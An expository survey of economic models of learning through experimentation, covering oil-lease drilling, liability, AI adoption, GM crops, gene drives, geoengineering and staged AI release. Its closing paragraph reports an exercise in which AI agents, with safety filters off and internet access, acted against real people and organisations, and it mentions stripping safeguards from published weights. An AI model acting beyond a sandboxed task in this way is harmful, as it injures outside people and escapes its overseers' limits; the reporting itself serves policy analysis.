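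Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give a simpler version. Each player divides her time between a safe activity that earns $s$ a year and a risky one that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If the risky activity is good, it produces successes at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year of full-time work, and earns an average of $g$ a year, which is more than $s$. If it is bad, it never succeeds. All the players see every result.

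A single success proves that the activity is good. Until then, the probability $p$ that it is good falls according to

$$dp=-K\lambda\,p(1-p)\,dt,$$

where $K$ is the number of players working on it full time, counting two half-time players as one. With a discount rate of $r$, a team of $N$ players who want the largest total payoff should give up when $p$ falls to

$$p_N=\frac{rs}{(r+N\lambda)(g-s)+rs}.$$

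Suppose $s$ is 1, $g$ is 2, and $r$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.05, so that a good activity succeeds on average once in twenty years of full-time work. A player who ignored learning would stop when the probability that the activity is good fell to 1/2. A lone player who values learning stops at 1/3, a team of two at 1/4 and a team of ten at 1/12.

Players who look after only themselves stop too early. At the point where a team should stop, one more trial costs as much as its information is worth to the whole team. The player who runs the trial bears all the cost but gets only 1/$N$ of the benefit, so she would rather stop sooner. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they stop trying at the same probability as a lone player would, however many players there are. The table shows the results when players start from even odds.

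| Who is trying | Probability at which they give up | Total years of work before giving up | Chance of giving up on a good activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, or any number acting separately | 1/3 | 14 | 1 in 2 |
| Team of two | 1/4 | 22 | 1 in 3 |
| Team of ten | 1/12 | 48 | 1 in 11 |

Players acting separately also slow down before they stop. When the probability has fallen to 0.4, two players together do about 27 per cent of the work that one would do alone.

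This model has no encouragement effect. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) gives two conditions for the effect: a pioneer's trial must make others more likely to try again later, and their later trials must be useful to the pioneer. In Keller and colleagues' model, only a success can make others more likely to try again, and after a success the pioneer has nothing left to learn. In Bolton and Harris's model, news arrives gradually, so a trial can encourage others and still leave the pioneer with more to learn.

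Players can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues show that players can come close to a team's total amount of experimentation if they swap roles infinitely often, in smaller and smaller turns. No player is then the last to experiment, and one who skips her turn loses the benefit of the next player's turn. But the players still learn more slowly than a team would. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds that sharing discoveries also counteracts free-riding, because knowledge grows faster and the prospect of better innovations later gives each innovator more reason to explore.

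### Waiting for the neighbours in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 oil and gas leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979, in areas without earlier exploratory drilling. A company lost its lease if it did not start exploring within five years. A well took about three months and cost about 1.5 million dollars at 1972 prices, and only about half of the explored tracts proved productive. With these figures, the war of attrition predicts that each of two neighbours will drill with a probability of about 5 per cent per quarter, and that both will wait until the last quarter with a probability of 15 per cent.

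For each year of the lease, the table gives the share of still-undrilled tracts that companies drilled that year. It groups tracts by how many the government sold in the same area and year.

| Tracts in the group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Companies drilled the most promising tracts early and put off many of the others until the leases were about to expire. They never drilled 24 per cent of the tracts, although they had paid millions of dollars for a typical lease. If neighbours had coordinated, they could have drilled one well after another and finished years before the deadline. Some companies in the smallest groups may have done this.

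Oil and gas prices hardly changed, after inflation, for most of the period, so waiting for higher prices is unlikely to explain the late rush before the deadline. Nor were companies just waiting for results from their own other tracts. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) reports that in an earlier sample of 1,056 tracts, companies with only one or two leases in an area delayed about as much as the rest.

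Companies were more likely to drill where their neighbours had drilled, but the number of successful wells nearby mattered less than the theory implies. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies may have seen their neighbours drilling before they learned the results. The timing of drilling is therefore good evidence that companies failed to coordinate, but weaker evidence that they were waiting to learn from one another.

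A neighbour's inactivity can also mislead a company. In Hendricks and Kovenock's model, each company has a private seismic survey. If a neighbour doesn't drill, the company concludes that the neighbour's survey probably showed poor prospects. Both may then let their leases expire, even when the two surveys together would have justified a well.

### Paying for trials and sharing results

A subsidy can correct this kind of delay. In the example where a dry well loses 2, a payment of just over 0.8 for drilling before any result is available makes going first better than going second. The government should offer the payment to only one company, so that the other waits for the result. If it offers the payment to both, both will drill at once and neither will learn from the other in time. If a dry well loses 5, just over 0.5 is enough, because the chosen company knows that its neighbour will never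 go first. Liability would not help in either case, because each company already bears its own losses.

Hendricks and Kovenock suggest giving neighbours leases of different lengths, since the company with the shorter lease cannot outwait the other. Private bargains are harder to arrange because a company that wants to buy its neighbour's lease has a reason to hide its own survey. Hendricks and Porter add that the company could lose an advantage in later auctions by revealing how it interprets seismic data.

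Sharing the results of wells makes each well more useful but gives companies more reason to wait for others to drill. Hodgson (2024) estimated both effects for the North Sea from 1964 to 1990 in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*. Companies there could usually keep well data confidential for five years, but they behaved as if they learned about 64 per cent of one another's results before publication. In Hodgson's simulations, removing the incentive to wait would have brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's total surplus by 52 per cent. Sharing every result immediately would have raised the surplus by 24 per cent if companies had not changed their drilling plans.

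But companies that expect to see every result will wait more. Hodgson's simulations give different net effects of sharing. In one, complete sharing lowers the discounted surplus from 5.35 to 4.72 billion dollars. In another, ending confidentiality raises it to 6.85 billion. Extending confidentiality to seven and a half years also gives a higher surplus than the five-year rule, so the best policy depends heavily on whether the gain from learning outweighs the loss from waiting.

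Hendricks and Kovenock point out that publishing surveys before anyone drills prevents some wasted wells, but that a company that learns of its neighbour's poor survey may also cancel a well that would have been worth drilling for what both companies would learn from it.

### When someone else bears the harm

The opposite problem arises when a trial harms people who have no say in it. In the valley from the earlier sections, development earns 0.5 now and later either gains 4 or loses 6, with equal probability. Any trial reveals which. Suppose the loss of 6 consists of a profit of 4 for the developer minus a harm of 10 to people downstream.

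A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses runs the smallest possible trial and expects a net gain of almost 2. A developer who pays for none of the harm develops the whole valley at once and earns 4.5, although the expected net result for everyone together is −0.5. A trial would not change his decision, because he would go ahead even if he knew that development was harmful.

Suppose that the law makes the developer pay a share $b$ of the harm. If $b$ is below 0.4, he still profits from development in the bad case, so he would continue even after a bad result. If $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, he would stop after a bad result, but he still prefers to develop the whole valley at first and collect the early earnings, despite the risk. He chooses the smallest trial only when $b$ is above 0.5.

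Legal liability may not be enough if the developer cannot pay for the harm. A developer who can pay at most 4 expects 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 from developing everything, so he develops everything even if he is liable for all the harm. To make him prefer a small trial, the government would have to require assets, insurance or a deposit worth more than 5. Harm that appears late causes a similar problem, because a company with an even chance of closing before then expects to pay for only half of it.

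Subsidizing trials would only reward a developer who already does too much. Sharing data would not restrain him either, but it could help a regulator stop him and save the owners of a similar valley from repeating the trial.

Sometimes a trial both risks harm to others and produces information that they can use. Suppose a fully liable company owns a fifth of the valley and has to develop all its land to get an answer. It expects to lose 0.1 on the trial, so it does nothing, although the result would be worth 1.6 to the other owners. A payment of just over 0.1 would make the trial worthwhile for the company. Without liability, the company would need no payment, but the other owners would develop their land whatever the trial revealed.

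### When the news itself can cause the failure

A single planner never loses by receiving free information, because she can ignore it. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) argues that information can be harmful when failure is permanent and beliefs can trigger it. In the model, several players share a system whose true condition they cannot see. They hold the same beliefs, update them correctly from public signals, and choose in advance how precise those signals will be. If their confidence falls below a certain level, they switch to actions that may destroy the system. Players cannot buy better information privately, and they earn nothing after a collapse.

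A bank run shows how this could work. Suppose that depositors think a bank has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and that they all withdraw if this estimate falls below 60 per cent. A run destroys the bank whether or not it is sound, and nothing else can close it in the short term. With no news, the bank survives. Suppose instead that an auditor publishes a report that is right eight times in ten. The report has a 32 per cent chance of being unfavourable, which would lower the depositors' confidence to 50 per cent and start a run. Half of the banks that fail this way are sound.

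News is dangerous here because confidence starts above the level that triggers a run. If it started at 50 per cent, depositors would run without any report, and a good report would save the bank half the time. More precise news is not always worse, contrary to Kirk's claim. A perfectly accurate report on the original bank would cause a run only 20 per cent of the time. Kirk's example with two lenders does not support the claim either. The formula gives a probability of default on a sound loan that falls to zero as the lenders' signals become exact, whereas Kirk concludes that default becomes certain.

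The danger in the bank example does not contradict the single-planner result, because a depositor who ignores the report cannot make the others ignore it. Kirk also measures the chance of survival with the players' responses held fixed, while the single-planner result is about the best expected payoff when the planner can choose her response. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the planner in the valley expects to learn the truth by waiting, the chance that the valley stays wild falls from 1 to 1/2, but her expected payoff rises from 0 to 2.

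Kirk also applies the argument to a colonial ruler who decides how much to extract from a colony and how precisely to observe the risk of revolt. This conflicts with the single-planner result if the ruler cares about expected revenue. With precise information, he could still extract what he would have extracted without it, so less precise information could help him only if he could not trust himself to keep to that plan.

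## Economic models of adopting a technology with unknown harms

Economists who apply these ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly people should adopt it. Some recommend adopting it slowly so that people can learn about its dangers first, while others recommend adopting it quickly because people will discover the dangers only by using it. Their models differ mainly in where the information comes from and whether people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful.

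### When time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back. For example, schools may be unable to stop using language models even after finding that they harm students' learning.

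In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as fast if none of them do. They justify this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Since waiting does not slow learning, a sector that waits gives up only the technology's extra output.

Let $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ be a sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates $g_N$ and $g_O$. Let $\mu$ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ its arrival rate, $\eta$ the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and $\rho$ the discount rate. If the damage is $D$ times the sector's new output, and $D$ is at least 1, the sector should adopt once

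$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(D-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is this year's gain, and the right side is the probability that a disaster occurs this year and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The two technologies start equally good, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. With these figures, the formula gives the following number of years without a disaster before a sector should adopt.

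| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | 18 | 9 |
| Three times its output | 35 | 48 |
| Five times its output | 43 | 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In the slower-growth case, the safer half of the sectors adopt between years 18 and 35, and the rest follow within eight years. Faster improvement brings forward the safest uses but delays the dangerous ones, because a more capable technology also does more damage in a sector that cannot stop using it. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with the gains from many later years of fast growth.

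This last result depends on the damage growing with the technology forever. If people could repair the damage after twenty years, fast growth would be a much weaker reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth favours more adoption when the damage is smaller than the sector's output.

In this model, firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, and sectors may adopt in the wrong order. For example, social media companies would be among the first to adopt if AI-generated disinformation were profitable for them, even if it were very harmful to democracy. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors and letting the others choose freely.

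### When use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares "lab learning", which comes from tests before release, with learning from use. Laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way after release, but they may miss harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it.

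A two-period example without discounting shows how much this matters. If everyone uses a technology, it earns 10 per period if it is harmless and loses 20 if it is harmful. A planner chooses the share of people who use it in the first period, then chooses again for the second. If harm is discovered through use, the chance of finding it before the second choice equals the share of people who used the technology in the first period. If it is discovered through the passage of time, she is certain to find it by then, even if nobody has used the technology. If adoption is irreversible, the first users have to continue in the second period.

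| What reveals harm | Can people stop using it? | Best first share if the chance of harm is 25% | Best first share if the chance of harm is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0 |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Time | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| Use | No | 75% | 46% |
| Time | No | 0 | 0 |

At a 35 per cent chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period if everyone uses the technology. If people can stop using it later, the planner's best choice depends on how the harm is revealed. If only use reveals it, she accepts the first-period loss for a 65 per cent chance of earning 10 in the second period, and expects 6 in total. If the harm becomes known over time even without use, she can wait, avoid the loss and expect 6.5.

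At a 25 per cent chance of harm, she expects to gain 2.5 in the first period. If people can stop using the technology, she therefore adopts it at once in either case. If they cannot stop and time reveals the harm, adopting at once adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5 in the second period, so she waits.

When use reveals the harm and people cannot stop, having more users makes her more likely to find the harm but also leaves more people stuck with it. If $p$ is the chance of harm and $x$ the first share, and she extends the technology to everyone unless she finds harm, her expected payoff is

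$$10(1-p)(1+x)-20p(1+x^2).$$

The best share is $(1-p)/4p$, capped at 1. The prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner adopt more slowly, and a mildly pessimistic one adopt sooner, than each would without it. Gans finds the same pattern. Learning from use therefore favours early adoption most clearly when adoption is reversible.

In this example, if people can stop using the technology, the planner should adopt it at once when the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. If they cannot stop, she should not adopt it at all when the chance of harm is above about 38 per cent. The formulas in Gans's 2024 draft give limits of 100 and 43 per cent, but those formulas do not follow from the draft's own payoffs. The error does not affect the main conclusion, which Gans (2025) repeats in the published version.

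The case for early adoption also requires the harm to appear before the next decision. If it appears later, as the delayed catastrophes in the threshold models do, early use reveals nothing that could inform that decision, and the first row of the table applies.

Gans also considers preparations that would make any harm less severe, such as stronger cybersecurity or support for workers who lose their jobs. These preparations make adoption safer. If people can stop using the technology, though, the preparations also reduce the benefit of discovering the harm early. He also recommends funding a variety of AI designs, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

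### How large a test should be

In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause in AI development. His formal model gives less support to small experiments. In the model, when adoption is reversible, it is always best to start with either everyone or no one using the technology, because a test on a tenth of the population has only a tenth of the chance of finding the harm.

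Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow small tests to be more informative. In their model, a test on $m$ users produces information with probability

$$\pi(m)=\left(\frac{m}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of users needed to be sure of getting it. The first users therefore add more to the chance of learning than later ones do.

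Suppose the chance of harm in the two-period example is 60 per cent. If everyone uses the technology, the expected loss in the first period is 8, and the option to use it later if it proves harmless is worth 4. Under Gans's assumption, the planner should never adopt it. If the chance of a clear answer is instead the square root of the share tested, she should test it on 6.25 per cent of people. This gives her a one-in-four chance of an answer and an expected payoff of 0.25 × 4 − 0.0625 × 8 = 0.5.

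Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that testing has no value if release is irreversible, and that a regulator should allow or forbid the technology at the outset. They get this result by giving the second period no weight. That assumption suits a technology that will spread to everyone once anyone has it, but it is too strong if only the test users are stuck with the technology. In the example, a test on about 1.4 per cent of people would still be worth 0.24, because the planner could keep the technology from everyone else.

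### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Making developers pay for harm works less well if they think harm is unlikely. Suppose that the regulator puts the chance of harm at 60 per cent and the developer at 20 per cent. Suppose also that the developer collects all the benefits, pays for all the harm and has enough money to do so. He still expects to earn 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the first period, so he releases the technology to everyone, while the regulator expects a loss of 8.

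An upfront tax could correct this, but only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. If the tax were lower for pessimistic developers, optimistic ones would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of test users and then approving or withdrawing the technology based on the results, which doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a test.

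Guerreiro and colleagues judge this policy to be best using the regulator's beliefs. In the example, the limited test is worth 4.5 more than immediate release if the chance of harm is 60 per cent, as the regulator believes. If the developer is right that it is 20 per cent, the test is worth 9.75 less, partly because it usually gives no clear answer and the regulator then forbids a technology that is probably harmless. They accept that liability can work well when developers know more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks.

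Other recent models also lead to different conclusions about regulation. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that when firms choose between two technologies, liability does better than advance restrictions in many cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who doesn't know how a developer will learn. The policy with the best worst-case outcome for her can be a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experimentation.

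### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Regulators can also keep learning after they approve a product. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a firm that pays for tests before launch and receives more evidence once the product is on sale. Under the best policy, the firm gives up if the probability that the product is good falls to a lower threshold during testing, and launches if the probability rises to an upper one. After launch, the firm withdraws the product if the probability falls to a third threshold between those two.

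A regulator may therefore be right to keep a product on the market even if she would not yet approve it as a new product. Before launch, she can learn from more tests, which cost money but harm no customers. Once the product is on the market, sales provide evidence without further testing costs, and withdrawing it would permanently end that learning, so a small expected loss can be worth accepting for a while.

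Without regulation, the firm in this model would launch without testing and never withdraw. If the firm receives all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one gives it the right incentives. But a vaccine also benefits people who do not buy it, so a manufacturer that had to pay for all the harm might give up on a vaccine worth developing. Lower liability could lead the firm to withdraw at the right time, but because the firm would then have less at stake than society does, it would give up on testing too readily and launch on too little evidence.

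If a regulator can order a product withdrawn, the firm earns profits until she does, so when tests are cheap it may collect more evidence before launching in order to stay on the market longer. If the regulator also controls approval, the firm still decides when to stop testing a disappointing product. It may continue too long if it receives most of the benefits but pays for none of the harm, and some liability can correct this. If most of the benefits go to others, Henry and colleagues recommend no liability and more lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal, to encourage testing.

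They compare this with American practice, which relies mainly on liability for ordinary products and on approval for drugs, with aircraft in between. The comparison gives the model some support, but these industries also differ in how easily courts can trace harm to a product. The case for lenient approval also depends on withdrawal stopping the harm. If people cannot stop using a technology, or its damage continues after they do, evidence gathered after launch is much less useful, and the regulator should require more beforehand.

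### When a precautionary cap helps

The planners in these models can change their policy whenever their beliefs change, but governments often have to follow simpler rules based on something they can measure. Louise Guillouet and David Martimort study this problem in a model where total past use of a technology may cross an unknown threshold unnoticed and permanently raise the yearly risk of catastrophe. The best action depends on both total use so far and the probability that total use has crossed the threshold. As in Liski and Salanié's model, that probability depends on how recently the total grew.

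Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, consider governments that base their decisions only on total use and can commit themselves only briefly. Today's government would like later ones to keep use low, so that people are more likely to survive to enjoy the later benefits. But each later government reconsiders the plan and has a reason to allow more use. Martimort and Guillouet interpret the precautionary principle as a cap on use that nobody can change for a fixed period. Such a cap can help, even though it prevents governments from responding to news. It has no benefit in their model if people can see at once that they have crossed the threshold, because later governments then have no reason to depart from the original plan.

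Guillouet and Martimort revise this argument in a later paper, *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), which shows that governments can follow the best plan if they can observe what their predecessors did. If they cannot, they are too cautious, so the precautionary principle describes a mistake instead of a remedy. An undated abstract of the paper adds that this mistake causes only minor losses. The 2026 version shows that a government can achieve the best result with a rule based on total use alone if it commits to the rule in advance. As long as everyone follows the plan, people can also infer from the total how quickly use has grown, and therefore what they should believe.

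Being unable to base policy directly on beliefs is therefore not enough to justify a cap. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) instead justify a cap on the grounds that the officials who make the decisions may have biased beliefs.

In the two-period example, where only use reveals the harm and people cannot stop, such a cap can raise or lower the expected payoff. Suppose the writers of a constitution put the chance of harm at 35 per cent but expect a future official to put it at 10 per cent. The official would adopt the technology for everyone at once. Limiting the first share to 46 per cent raises the expected payoff from −1 to 1 if the writers are right, but lowers it from 14 to 10.7 if the official is right. The writers therefore need good reason to think the official will be too optimistic, since uncertainty about the harm does not justify the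 cap by itself.

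## Staged release of organisms, climate interventions and AI systems

Instead of fixing a cap for a set period, regulators can let it rise with the evidence. In a staged release, they begin with a small or contained trial and allow a larger one only if the results are good enough. This limits the damage if three conditions hold:

1. The small stage predicts what the large one will do.
2. Any harm shows before the next stage begins.
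3. People can stop the release at that stage, and the harm then stops too.

How much a small stage can predict about a larger one depends on the information production function. Small stages can also mislead, because if a harm arises only at a large scale, every smaller trial will look safe.

How soon harm shows matters more when the stages grow quickly. Suppose a company plants a new crop on one field in the first year, ten more in the second, a hundred more in the third and a thousand more in the fourth, and stops when it sees harm. If the harm shows by the end of a field's first season, the company has damaged one field. If it takes two seasons to show, the company has planted 11 fields, and if it takes three, 111. Waiting three years between stages would limit the damage to one field in all three cases, but the company would need nine years instead of three to reach the largest stage.

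### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, meaning any intentional release without specific containment measures to limit their contact with people and the environment. According to its preamble, the effects of such releases "may be irreversible". Under its "step by step" principle, developers reduce containment and enlarge the release gradually. They may take each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can, so an inconclusive trial does not allow them to proceed. Before a company may sell a genetically modified crop, the European Union also requires satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that the crop could affect.

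Most crops are fairly easy to withdraw because farmers resow them each year. Maize has no native wild relatives in Europe and seldom survives outside fields, so it largely disappears when farmers stop planting it. Oilseed rape is harder to withdraw because it sheds seeds that can sprout years later, and it can cross with wild turnip.

Greenhouse and laboratory work can show what a new plant contains and whether it poisons the insects that eat it. The directive also requires field tests because indoor work can't show how far pollen travels in the wind or how farmers will change their spraying.

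A small field test can miss harm that widespread use would cause. Suppose a crop halves the number of butterflies in the fields where it grows. A trial on 1 per cent of a district would reduce the district's butterflies by 0.5 per cent, which no survey could distinguish from an ordinary yearly change. If farmers later planted the crop on 80 per cent of the district, the loss would be 40 per cent. Researchers could count butterflies within the trial plots instead, but butterflies flying in from neighbouring farms would hide some of the loss, and far fewer would fly in once most farms grew the crop.

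An annex to the European Union's directive requires the risk assessment to cover delayed and indirect effects as well as immediate and direct ones. The assessment has to rely on ecological reasoning and models for effects that no trial plot can reveal. Commercial planting then becomes another stage of the experiment. The directive partly treats it as one, since companies must monitor a crop after approval and their first consent lasts at most ten years. As in Henry and colleagues' model of approval and withdrawal, these rules protect people only against harm that stops when planting stops.

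### Gene drives that spread by themselves

An animal with one modified and one unmodified copy of a gene normally passes the modified copy to half of its offspring. A gene drive raises this share to nearly all of them. In a common design, the drive cuts the unmodified copy, and the cell repairs the cut using the modified copy as a template. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria or to make them unable to transmit it.

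A simple model shows why a small release may not stay small. Let $w$ be the share of gene copies in a population that are unmodified. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share $w^2$ of the next generation starts life with two unmodified copies. With a perfect drive and no cost to the carriers' health, only these mosquitoes pass on unmodified copies, so after $n$ generations the share is

$$w_n=w_0^{\,2^n}.$$

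If one mosquito in a thousand initially carries two modified copies of the gene, 64 per cent of all copies are modified after ten generations and 98 per cent after twelve. A release one-tenth as large reaches the same levels only three or four generations later, and a mosquito generation lasts weeks. In this model, a smaller release delays the drive's takeover but does not prevent it.

Real gene drives may spread more slowly or fail because carriers may be less healthy, a faulty repair can make a gene resistant to the drive, or a handful of released mosquitoes may die before breeding. Some designs spread only above a certain frequency or stop after several generations, so they could be easier to confine. But a regulator cannot count on failure to keep a trial small if the developer is trying to make a drive that succeeds.

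The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends testing modified mosquitoes in four phases, which GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* summarises. Researchers start with laboratory studies and small indoor cages, then move to large outdoor cages or sites from which the mosquitoes are unlikely to spread, then to open releases, and finally to surveillance after adoption. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes*, the first edition, specified that tests of gene drives should begin under physical confinement. The second edition, *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), has clearer criteria for moving between phases, according to FNIH's *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes*.

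Field projects were still limited to mosquitoes without gene drives when the second edition appeared. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes two of them. Target Malaria, a research alliance, had made one very small release of sterile males in Burkina Faso to prepare for later trials. The company Oxitec was testing fertile males in Brazil and the United States, with a modification meant to suppress the local population for slightly longer and then disappear. Governments were still working on common rules in 2024, when the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) recorded a meeting of experts drafting voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive mosquitoes.

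Releasing sterile males is a safe early stage because the modification dies with them. Researchers can learn how far the males fly, how long they live and whether local people accept the project. But the sterility that lets researchers stop the trial also means they learn little about how a gene drive would spread at a later stage, because a drive spreads through inheritance.

Cages can show whether a gene drive spreads, but they are too small to reveal rare events. If resistance arises in one mosquito in a million, a cage with 1,000 mosquitoes per generation has about a 2 per cent chance of producing a resistant one in 20 generations, while a wild population of ten million would produce about ten in every generation. Cages also leave out the predators, competitors and seasons that determine what happens to the rest of the ecosystem.

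A trial on an isolated island would be more realistic, but isolation can fail. If each year brings a 2 per cent chance that a carrier escapes and establishes the gene drive on the mainland, a five-year trial has about a 10 per cent chance of becoming a full release. Before approving the trial, a regulator should therefore ask whether that risk is acceptable when nobody yet knows how the drive behaves in the wild.

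### How large a test of solar geoengineering must be

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with fine droplets in the stratosphere. In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could test this method without deploying it at full scale. They gave two reasons. First, material injected into an existing cloud makes its droplets grow, and larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively, so a small release into clean air does not show how much material a lasting cloud would need. Second, natural variation in the weather would hide a small test's effects on the climate.

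MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, answered the second of these arguments with a calculation. They ran a climate model twelve times for 500 simulated years, raising and lowering the sunlight in cycles of 2 to 64 years. Switching a test on and off in this way makes its effects easier to separate from natural variation and from gradual global warming. If the test has a peak strength of $u$ watts per square metre and lasts $N$ years, the standard error of the measured response, as a share of that response, is

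$$\sigma=\frac{1}{s\,u\sqrt N}.$$

Here $s$ measures how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. In their model it is 0.83 for global temperature, 0.66 for rainfall over land, 0.33 for temperature in India and 0.27 for Indian rainfall. The table applies the formula to a test of strength 1.

| What researchers measure | Years needed for a 50% error | Years needed for a 25% error |
|---|---|---|
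| Global temperature | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 55 | 219 |

Fully offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 3.7 watts per square metre, so this test is more than a quarter of a full deployment. A test half as strong would take four times as long. Even at full strength, researchers would need 16 years to measure the effect on Indian rainfall to within 25 per cent.

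Smaller tests can still rule out extreme outcomes. MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that a ten-year test at about 0.4 watts per square metre would show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the temperature response to a full deployment was no more than 1.5°C above the measured estimate. This bound is loose, since the model's response to a doubling of carbon dioxide over the relevant period is 2.2°C. It would be useful mainly to people worried that the climate is far more sensitive than most estimates suggest.

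The effects of a short test also differ from those of a long deployment. Land responds to dimmer sunlight faster than the ocean does, and the contrast between them affects the monsoon. In the model, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global cooling can be about seven times as large in a two-year cycle as in the long run. Volcanic eruptions are also brief, so they are misleading as evidence in the same way. Other effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, are too slow to appear in a short test, so researchers would still need climate models to extrapolate from a few years to a century.

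Local harm would be particularly hard to detect. At a strength of 1, confirming a temperature change in one small region would take over 50 years in most of the world, and confirming a rainfall change would take even longer. If a country's harvest failed during the test, scientists could not say with confidence whether the test caused it. Harm that is hard to detect may also be small. But a rule that allowed the next stage unless someone had proved local harm would almost always allow it.

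Researchers could stop a brief, weak test of solar geoengineering without much trouble. Stopping a strong deployment after decades would be far more dangerous, because the warming it had masked would return quickly.

MacMynowski and colleagues only partly answer Robock and colleagues, because they dimmed the sun in their model instead of adding droplets, and so did not test whether droplets in an established cloud would grow too large. Small outdoor experiments can show how droplets first form, or how sea salt rises into low clouds, without measurably affecting the climate, but they can't replace a test on a lasting cloud. MacMynowski and colleagues also accept that a globally detectable test "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment". The two groups differ mainly over whether researchers would learn enough from such a test to justify its risks. On these figures, governments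 that want the option by 2050 would have to start testing decades earlier or decide without the results.

### Releasing AI systems in stages

Developers who favour gradual deployment of AI argue, like Gans, that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people use a system. Releasing modest improvements one at a time gives users and governments time to notice problems and adapt before the next release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. In these respects, AI suits staged release better than a gene drive does.

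One difficulty with staging the release of AI systems is that a developer can either offer the same model to more people or replace it with a more capable one, whereas a new crop remains the same plant as farmers sow more of it. A year without trouble among a thousand users is some evidence about what the same model will do with a million. It is weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things the old one could not attempt.

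Withdrawal also becomes harder once people depend on a system, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where some sectors cannot switch back. It becomes impossible if the developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model without supervision and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot delete the copies. Publishing weights can produce more information than a hosted service, because outside researchers can study the model and repair its faults, but the developer can no longer act on that information by recalling the model.

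A developer can offer a hosted version first, but this predicts little about what people will do after they remove the safeguards. It could also pay a closed group of testers to try removing them before publication. Such a trial can show that the safeguards are weak, but not that they will withstand every outsider who tries in later years.

Some harm may occur before release. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

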